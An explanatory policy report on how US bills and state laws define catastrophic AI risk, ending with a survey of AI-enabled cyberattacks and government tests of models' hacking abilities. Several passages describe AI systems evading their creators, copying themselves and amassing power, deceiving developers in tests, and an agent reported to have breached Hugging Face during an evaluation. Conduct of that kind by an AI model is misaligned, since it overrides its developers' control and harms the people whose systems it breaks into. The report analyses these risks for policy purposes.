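# Catastrophic AI Risk as a Basis for Federal AI Policy Priorities in the United States

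## What does "catastrophic AI risk" mean, and how did it enter federal policy?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence system will cause harm on a very large scale, or help people cause it. In United States policy, the term mainly refers to cyberattacks, weapons made with AI help, and AI systems that act outside human control. California and New York have enacted laws based on the concept, members of Congress have written federal bills around it, and leading AI companies use it to organize their safety policies. Definitions differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. Some legislators use the word for an incident that kills or badly injures a little over fifty people, while some scholars reserve it for events that kill millions.

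### Probability, severity and the basic vocabulary

A risk has two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose one kind of accident has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 50 people, and another has a 1-in-2-million chance of killing a million. Both come to an expected 0.5 deaths a year, but few governments would treat them alike. The smaller accident will more likely than not happen within a lifetime, and hospitals can cope with it. The larger one will probably never happen, but it would overwhelm any response. Multiplying hides this difference, so analysts of extreme risks tend to keep probability and severity separate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) accordingly describes risk in terms of possible events, their consequences and their likelihood.

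"Catastrophic" describes only the severity of a risk, so a catastrophic risk can be likely or remote. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main House bill on the subject, the *FRONTIER Act*, with four colleagues in July 2026. The bill uses numbers to define how severe a catastrophic risk must be, but describes its probability only as "foreseeable and material".

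Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system. Chin describes the weapons case as a chain of events: a model contains knowledge useful for making a weapon, someone releases the weapon, and mass injury and death follow, all while the model works as designed. The same biological knowledge also serves medical research, so the danger depends on who uses it and for what.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against or beyond what its developer or user allows and they cannot readily stop it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a severe version in which the system evades its creators, gathers resources, copies itself and amasses power. Milder versions may harm nobody. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of a covered model would count as a "critical safety incident" even without casualties,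 but it would contribute to a catastrophic risk only if large-scale harm could foreseeably follow.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most US drafters identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, instead defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed figure for computing power. A computation threshold is easy to administer because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But the count is only a proxy for what the model can do, and it can become less reliable as training methods improve.

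Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools and information available. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with an ordinary internet connection, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is five percentage points. A model that correctly recites a textbook may provide almost no uplift. The FRONTIER Act includes a rough version of this test for weapons, counting only assistance "that is not publicly available."

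### One word for harms of very different size

Federal emergency law had a similar term long before the AI bills. The statute that Congress passed in 2006 after Hurricane Katrina defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that brings "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption" to an area, but it sets no numerical threshold. Emergency managers can work without one because they apply the term to a disaster that has already struck or to a general plan for one. An AI developer has to judge in advance whether a model could lead to a catastrophe, and a vague definition gives the developer, and any court that later reviews the decision, much less guidance than a number would.

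Drafters of AI legislation have therefore used numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's statute uses the same two figures, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Serious injuries count toward the 50, so an incident could meet the casualty threshold without any deaths. Zhang and colleagues use a similar threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars, which they compare to the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan. A catastrophe in this sense is about as bad as a major flood or earthquake, which most large countries have experienced.

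The two best-known company policies set much higher thresholds. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework used nearly the same figures to define "severe harm", but counted grave injuries as well as deaths. Companies revise these documents, so other versions may give different figures.

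The companies say much less about probability. After a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria for risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, called for a stated probability and severity. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on this group of criteria, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. An outsider who knows only that a company wants to avoid thousands of deaths cannot tell whether it would accept a 1-in-100 chance of them or a 1-in-a-million chance. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

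Academic thresholds are higher still. Chin sets the level at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. In their 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković drew the boundary loosely. They would count an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not one with 10,000 deaths (200 times the American threshold) or $10 billion in losses.

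Existential risk is the most extreme category. Congress has defined it in the U.S. Code as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". Philosophers generally use the term more broadly. Bostrom includes any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life, and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both would consider a permanent global totalitarian regime an existential catastrophe, though it would not meet the statutory definition.

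| Where the definition comes from | Term | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal emergency law, 2006 | Catastrophic incident | Extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area; no number |
| FRONTIER Act and California's statute | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI (2025) | Catastrophic risk; severe harm | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
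| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses clearly qualifies |
| Federal law, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction |

Chin's threshold is tens of thousands of times the number of victims in the bills' threshold, and evidence about one level of harm applies poorly to another. A researcher may have good reason to think that AI could help someone cause a billion-dollar cyberattack but no reason to think it could end civilization. Likewise, calling extinction speculative is a weak objection to a bill that starts at 50 casualties. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged officials, companies and journalists to distinguish between "catastrophic" and "existential" for the sake of precision (CNAS, 2024). Not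 everyone does this. The World Internet Conference's contributors put both into a single category with no numerical threshold.

### How the term reached federal law

The vocabulary came from the general study of disasters. Scholars in this field asked what could do lasting damage to all of humanity, and AI was one of many candidates. In the early 2000s, Bostrom published a classification of existential risks that sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and he listed a "badly programmed" superintelligence among them. The 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* placed AI beside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war.

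Congress adopted that frame in 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which a committee advanced on December 13, began as a plan for an interagency committee. The version that became law ten days later, as part of a much larger defense act, gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The law, now in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress required a report with expert estimates of such risks over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately.

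The statute does not name AI, but its list of threats ends with intentional and accidental threats from "emerging technologies". Congress also asked for a new report only once every ten years, an interval better suited to natural hazards such as volcanoes than to software, which changes quickly.

Public attention to AI as a danger on this scale came the following year. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did many prominent researchers. The signatories gave no probability and described no route to extinction, so the statement is evidence of little more than what informed people feared. In November 2023 the United States, China and more than two dozen other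 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm, deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The declaration moved the meaning of "catastrophic" away from extinction and toward identifiable kinds of attack and accident.

The State Department commissioned a report from the firm Gladstone AI. The report compared the risks of advanced AI with those of weapons of mass destruction and blamed much of the danger on competition among the leading laboratories, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (March 2024).

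The assessment under the 2022 Act also appeared in 2024, after the one-year deadline for the first report. The Department of Homeland Security had turned to a research center that the RAND Corporation runs for it. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024), reviews the unclassified literature on six threats. It gives a supervolcanic eruption of the largest class an annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2 percent over 30 years. An asteroid big enough to devastate the globe hits Earth roughly once in 10 million years. Published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

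Willis and colleagues gave no figure for AI in their summary. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling. They expected AI to worsen existing dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and thought it might also destabilize economies and governments or leave humans disempowered. They marked AI as not applicable in their list of ways to respond to and recover from each kind of disaster, because nobody could say what an AI disaster would look like.

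The lack of an estimate does not mean the risk is low. The researchers studied threats to civilization in the literature of 2024. They did not ask how likely an AI incident with 51 casualties might be, which is the question relevant to later bills.

### What presidents, Congress and the agencies can each do

A president can sign an executive order in a day, without a vote, to direct how federal agencies use the powers and money they already have. An order's main advantage over a statute is speed, since a statute needs majorities in both chambers and usually takes months or years of negotiation. But the next president can revoke an order as quickly as it was signed, and only Congress can create a crime or appropriate money. Congress can also displace state law, which an order by itself generally cannot. Zhang and colleagues point out that an executive order of December 2025 did not by itself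 displace the AI laws of California and New York.

Two agencies come up often in this debate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works to protect systems that an attacker might use an AI model against. It helps defend civilian federal networks and works with the owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

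The choice of department reflects a change in purpose. In 2022 Congress assigned responsibility for catastrophic risk to emergency managers, who prepare the country for disasters from any source. The proposed FRONTIER Act would assign it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would supervise the companies that build the models.

### What the definition decides

Policymakers now use the concept in four ways. One is to rank harms, since those below the threshold get less attention, or none, under the same law. Because the harm must come from a single incident, ten thousand separate frauds that cost their victims $1 billion in total would not qualify, but one cyberattack that caused slightly more than that in property damage would. The House bill's list of dangerous conduct omits environmental damage and geopolitical instability, which Chin treats as catastrophic AI risks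 in their own right.

They also use it to decide which developers to regulate. Thresholds for computing power and company size serve as proxies for the ability to cause a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise those thresholds so that they cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others.

Covered companies would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk, publish how they manage it and report certain incidents. If the risk became imminent, the government could issue an emergency order restricting a model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

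Finally, the definition divides federal from state authority. The Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules, and Trahan's summary describes a bar on new state obligations for developers concerning frontier catastrophic risk. A broader definition would therefore extend federal duties to more dangers but also prevent states from imposing new obligations to address them. If the federal duties are weak, the public could end up with less protection than before.

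## How do laws and bills define a catastrophic risk?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence and lists three exclusions. Its sponsors drew the bill from a much larger discussion draft they had released in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft by subject because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Trahan's office outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, but no new bill text had followed a week later, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

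Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk has to meet five conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
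- In that incident the model helps with a weapon, attacks or commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

### Probability and cause

The bill defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is important enough to affect a decision. A developer therefore could not dismiss a danger merely because it has never happened, but would not have to plan for every logical possibility. Many risks fall between these extremes. For example, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people comes to an expected ten deaths a year. Lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material, because it is so unlikely but the toll would be so large.

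Because the definition covers only "foreseeable" risks, it also excludes a disaster that nobody could have anticipated, however many people it kills. The government might still hear of such a disaster as a critical safety incident if it involved a loss of control.

The test for cause covers what the developer does with the model, including how it stores the model. A company that has released nothing could present a catastrophic risk if it guards a dangerous model so badly that thieves could copy it. The model must contribute materially to the harm, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. If a terrorist releases a pathogen, a model that solved the hardest step in making it has surely contributed materially, even though the terrorist is chiefly to blame. Minor help, such as correcting the spelling in the terrorist's manifesto, does not meet the test.

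The wording gives little help with cases between those two examples. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 30 to 40 percent, the definition does not settle whether that increase is material. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. That phrase is arguably harder to satisfy than "contribute," because a model might not have enabled a harm that the group could already have caused without it.

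One of the three exclusions covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the main test, but it protects a developer whose model was only an incidental part of a harmful system.

### Counting the harm

The bill's casualty threshold is at least 51 victims. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the figures as "50+" and "$1B+", which would include exactly 50 people and exactly $1 billion, but the bill requires more than each. Other short descriptions leave out the injured. One is the executive summary of *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It gives the American casualty thresholds in deaths alone, which makes the federal test look stricter than it is.

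The bill does not define "serious injury." Whether it would cover a chemical release that kills five people and sends sixty to hospital overnight would depend on whether those hospital stays count as serious injuries. The two thresholds are also alternatives, and the bill has no provision for combining them. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million in property meets neither, but a warehouse fire that costs $1.1 billion and hurts nobody could qualify.

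The definition of "property" covers tangible and intangible property but excludes "the loss of value of equity", meaning a fall in the price of shares. Without that exclusion, a one-day fall in a large company's stock could reach $1 billion. Including intangible property broadens the definition, which could then cover stolen cryptocurrency, erased data or perhaps trade secrets. The common shorthand "property damage" is narrower than the text, which also counts property that is lost but not damaged.

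Lost income is harder to classify. If a cyberattack closes a port for two weeks and the port's customers lose $1.5 billion in sales, a court would have to decide whether expected sales count as property. If not, the definition could exclude much of the economic harm from an attack on infrastructure, where the interruption may cost far more than the repairs.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out that the June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, although the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all did. The July bill includes this requirement, so a developer would not have to add up small harms over a model's lifetime. But the bill does not define "incident", so malware that spreads through 200 hospitals over three months could count as one incident, because it has one origin, or as 200, because each hospital suffered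 its own break-in.

### What the model has to do

A large harm is not enough by itself. The model has to behave in one of the ways that the bill lists.

The FRONTIER Act includes help with developing or releasing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, but only if that help is not publicly available. Cyber weapons are an important addition to what the state bills cover. According to CSIS, those bills cover models that help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that models carry out with limited human control. Neither category fits well when a criminal uses a model to write malware and then runs the attack personally. The FRONTIER Act covers that use of the model directly if malware counts as a cyber weapon, a term the bill does not define.

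A model's own conduct counts if there is "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" and the conduct is either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it. The comparison with a person is necessary because criminal law has no way to convict software. But murder and theft normally depend on the offender's state of mind, and the bill does not explain how to judge that for a model.

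The list of crimes also omits manslaughter and negligence. Suppose a model runs a chemical plant with nobody watching, misreads a sensor and kills 60 workers. A human operator who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder, so the deaths might fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded control. The word "meaningful" is also unclear. If a supervisor approved every step without reading it, the developer would have an incentive to argue that this counted as meaningful oversight.

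"Evading control" covers a model that escapes the control of its developer or of a user. Here the bill does not require any crime. It is unclear whether a stolen model qualifies. Such a model is outside its developer's control, but it may obey the thief perfectly, and "evading" seems to describe something the model does, not something done to it.

Besides the exclusion for other software, the bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can already get in substantially similar form. The government exclusion would cover a lawful military cyber operation, for example, but not unlawful federal operations or the activity of states or foreign governments.

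### How the other laws compare

Three state measures define catastrophic risk in terms close to the federal definition. Newsom signed California's SB 53, written by the sponsor of SB 1047, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and was later amended, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. The table compares them with the two federal texts. The routes listed for the June draft come from the press summary in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

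| Measure | Harm | Causal test | What the model does | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, with no figure; at least $500 million in damage; or other grave harm to public safety | Model caused or materially enabled the harm | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; serious crime with limited human oversight | Publicly accessible information; other software |
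| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Material contribution; single incident | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight; evading control | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; other software |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same figures; casualty threshold cut from 100 to 50 | Single incident | Same three kinds of conduct | Future of Privacy Forum notes no difference from SB 53 |
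| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same figures | Single incident | Same three kinds of conduct | Future of Privacy Forum notes no difference from SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Same figures | No single-incident requirement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; harmful autonomous action | Future of Privacy Forum notes no difference from the state laws |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Same figures | Material contribution; single incident | Adds cyber weapons to the weapons of mass destruction; otherwise as SB 53 | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; other software |

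The definitions converged partly through political selection. SB 1047, which had the broadest definition in the table and heavier duties than its successors, failed. SB 53 then became law with a narrower definition and lighter duties, which gave legislators elsewhere a text that the governor of a large, technology-dependent state had signed.

State lawmakers also coordinated their bills with one another, according to CSIS, and heard from mostly the same civil society groups and the same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress had a further reason to borrow from the states because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace state rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones to be replaced. A federal law can replace them more cleanly if its definition covers the same risks.

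Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the definition is correct, because a legislature that copies another is mostly repeating the other's judgment rather than reaching its own. The agreement is also incomplete. In CSIS's comparison, Michigan's bill kept the older figure of 100. The European Union takes a different approach, and its rules define a "serious incident" to include a single death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights.

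### When a risk is imminent, and when it is acceptable

The FRONTIER Act also defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that such a risk exists before issuing a final emergency order against a model.

Because the word "present" describes the risk, a risk could meet the definition today even if the harm would come in ten years. On this literal reading, almost any catastrophic risk that exists now would be imminent, and the word "imminent" would add nothing. The surrounding text suggests a narrower meaning. The bill normally requires the Secretary to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but it allows an exception when the risk is so imminent that there is no time. That exception makes sense only if some risks are more urgent than others. A court would probably read the definition narrowly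 for this reason, but a Secretary who wanted broad powers could argue for the literal reading.

"Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Government-licensed private assessors, called independent verification organizations, would judge the largest developers against this standard. If an assessor simply multiplies probability by damage, a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $1 billion. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would fail.

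This is a test of net benefit, so a model can pass without safeguards that are well worth their cost. For example, a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk in the passing example would save an expected $500 million, but the definition would not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Under many safety rules, the test is instead whether a company has taken all reasonable precautions. The definition also does not consider who benefits and who bears the risk. A model could pass because its users and owners benefit greatly, even if most of the risk falls on people who never use it.

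A model could also fail this test without posing an imminent risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the standard but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Its criticism is strongest if "imminent" has the narrow meaning. On the literal reading, the Secretary could act much sooner, but would be using a power meant for emergencies.

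### Five invented cases

If a criminal used a frontier model to write malware that shut down several hospitals, and 60 patients died, the case would probably count as a catastrophic risk. More than 50 people died, one release of malware looks like one incident, and the model helped develop what most people would call a cyber weapon. Because a person directed the attack, the case depends on the weapons provision, not the one for unsupervised conduct. The defense could show that equivalent code was already public, or that some of the patients would have died anyway, which matters because the count is only nine above the minimum. The same deaths would be harder to cover under the state laws, as CSIS describes them, because the malware is not a weapon of mass destruction and the model did not act on its own.

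Under the July bill, a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each do not count, even though they total $2 billion, because each is a separate incident. They might have qualified under the June draft if the models had acted without meaningful oversight. The July bill is less clear about related frauds. One agent that plans a campaign and contacts a thousand victims in a weekend has arguably caused one incident, and "theft by false pretense" is on the list of crimes.

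A model that repeats published laboratory facts presents no catastrophic risk under the bill, even if someone later uses those facts in a weapon. The weapons provision does not cover publicly available assistance, and a separate exclusion applies to public information. But a model can give assistance that is not publicly available while drawing only on public information. It may do so by collecting fifty scattered papers, identifying which are wrong and explaining why an experiment keeps failing. The exclusion also requires a public source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on it by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The weapons provision has no such limit, and a developer might argue that a freely downloadable model had already made the assistance public.

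A trading system could cause a $5 billion market loss without damaging any physical property. The bill expressly excludes losses in share prices. The exclusion does not cover losses in bonds, currencies or cryptocurrency, which are intangible property, but it is unclear whether a lower price is "damage to, or loss of" an asset the owner still holds. A developer would argue that it is not, and an opponent would reply that Congress would not have needed to exclude falling share prices unless falling prices could otherwise count. Even then, the loss would qualify only if the model had also stolen something, attacked a computer system or evaded control, and a badly designed trading strategy does none of these.

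The last case is an agent that breaks into a company's network but kills nobody and destroys nothing. The break-in does not cause catastrophic harm, but the definition concerns risk, and the break-in may be good evidence that the same model could foreseeably do far worse. If the agent escaped its developer's control, the break-in would also be a critical safety incident. It might not be one if a person told the agent to break in and could have stopped it at any time.

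In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House rival to the FRONTIER Act, covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast's report on the bill suggests, this wording could exclude the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill by days. The FRONTIER Act is better drafted on this point because it exempts evaluations only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception, and its loss-of-control provision has no exception for testing.

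### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that the line between 50 and 51 casualties is arbitrary. The bill contains no findings that explain its figures, and California's drafters cut their casualty threshold from 100 to 50 before SB 53 passed. The bill's figures also imply, strangely, that each casualty is equivalent to about $20 million in property damage ($1 billion divided by 51), whether the victim died or survived with a serious injury.

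A fixed line can still be useful when its exact position is hard to justify, partly because moving it would often change little. Thresholds for computation, revenue and spending determine which companies the bill covers, not the casualty figure. The casualty figure applies to forecasts, and no developer can predict whether a misused model would kill 45 people or 55. For some dangers the exact figure hardly matters, because a model that could help someone infect 51 people with a contagious disease could probably help infect thousands. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where losses of $900 million and $1.1 billion are both easy to imagine.

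The threshold also limits what officials can do. The Secretary could halt the work of a very valuable company, and a judge reviewing the order would need a standard to measure it against. Under SB 1047's category of other grave harms to public safety, an official who disliked a company could have found some danger to cite. The Secretary has less discretion if the order must explain how a model could kill or badly injure more than 50 people in one incident.

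Congress set a similar threshold in the federal terrorism insurance program, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The program uses a loss threshold of $5 million for certain acts of terrorism. A bill that passed the House in June 2026 would raise it to $10 million from 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. The sponsor noted that nobody has ever made a claim under the program, so it shows that legislators can set and revise a threshold for a rare disaster but not how well the threshold would work in one.

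The FRONTIER Act's weak point may be how its definition of catastrophic risk gets updated. The regulator can raise the coverage thresholds, partly to keep up with inflation, but not the definition's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the definition would slowly take in smaller losses. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft would have required yearly recommendations on whether to update key definitions. Under the July text, Congress would have to notice the problem on its own and pass an amendment.

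## How could AI cause a catastrophic cyberattack, and what has happened so far?

By early December 2026, no investigator had publicly shown that an AI model materially contributed to a cyberattack above the federal bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses. Attackers were using AI in many smaller incidents. One theft that autumn far exceeded the dollar threshold, but nobody has established what part AI played in it. Over the same year, models became much better at breaking into test networks, so past harm may be a poor guide to the next few years.

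### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Breaking into a computer network normally takes skilled people, who have to map the network, find a weakness, work out how to use it, and repeat the process on each machine between the entry point and the valuable systems. An AI agent, which is a model that can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one, can do much of this work. This makes attacks cheaper, because computing time replaces some of the experts' hours, and faster, because the agent can read the result of one attempt and start the next within seconds. It also lets ten people, who could attack only a few companies at once on their own, run hundreds of copies of an agent if they can pay for the computing.

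Most break-ins are still far from catastrophic. To cause $1 billion in damage, an attacker usually has to reach many organizations, or one that many others depend on, and damage systems that their owners cannot quickly restore.

NotPetya did this in June 2017, years before AI models could write useful malware. Russian military hackers hid the program in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that many companies in Ukraine used. It spread by itself, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March but many organizations had not patched. It also collected passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network. Victims could not recover their scrambled files by paying the ransom. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild thousands of servers, and its staff recovered a crucial directory only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected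 one copy. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, ten times the bill's threshold, although that figure includes lost business, which might not count as property.

The attack succeeded on that scale because the software supplier had poor security, customers were slow to patch, company networks had few internal barriers, and some backups sat on the same network as the originals. AI can help an attacker find more organizations with these failures, though it does not create them.

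Suppose criminals attack 1,000 companies, get into 100, and find that 10 have no usable backups. If each of those 10 loses $20 million, the total is $200 million. With AI agents, the same criminals might attack 10,000 companies at the same success rate and cause $2 billion in losses, although no attack is more sophisticated. If nine in ten of the companies without usable backups then created them, the total would fall back to $200 million. The criminals would still get into 1,000 companies, and the bill might treat each intrusion as a separate incident.

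A cyberattack can cause mass casualties only if it interrupts something that keeps people alive, such as hospital care or winter heating, for longer than staff can work around the outage. In June 2024, ransomware disabled a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations, and one hospital trust later found that a delayed test had contributed to a patient's death. The attack was severe, but confirmed deaths were far below 50. The true number is hard to establish because some patients would have died anyway.

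### What the models can do in tests

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

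AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the task in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models can do the task, but the samples are too small to show reliably which is better at it. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The network was also an easy target because the models started with access to it, no defenders were active, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, included the kind of equipment that controls physical machinery, and attacks on such equipment are more likely to cause casualties than attacks on office computers. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer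 part, but the newer version completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. However, the exact rate is much less certain than the upward direction, because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more and AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the set.

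AISI next spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

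GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which a government or a large criminal group could easily afford.

Several conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, and no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test ended when a model gained administrative control, so it did not measure whether the model could destroy data or defeat backups. The twelve runs measure how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into one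 network, but they are little evidence of what share of real networks it could break into.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

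Anthropic said in April that its Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

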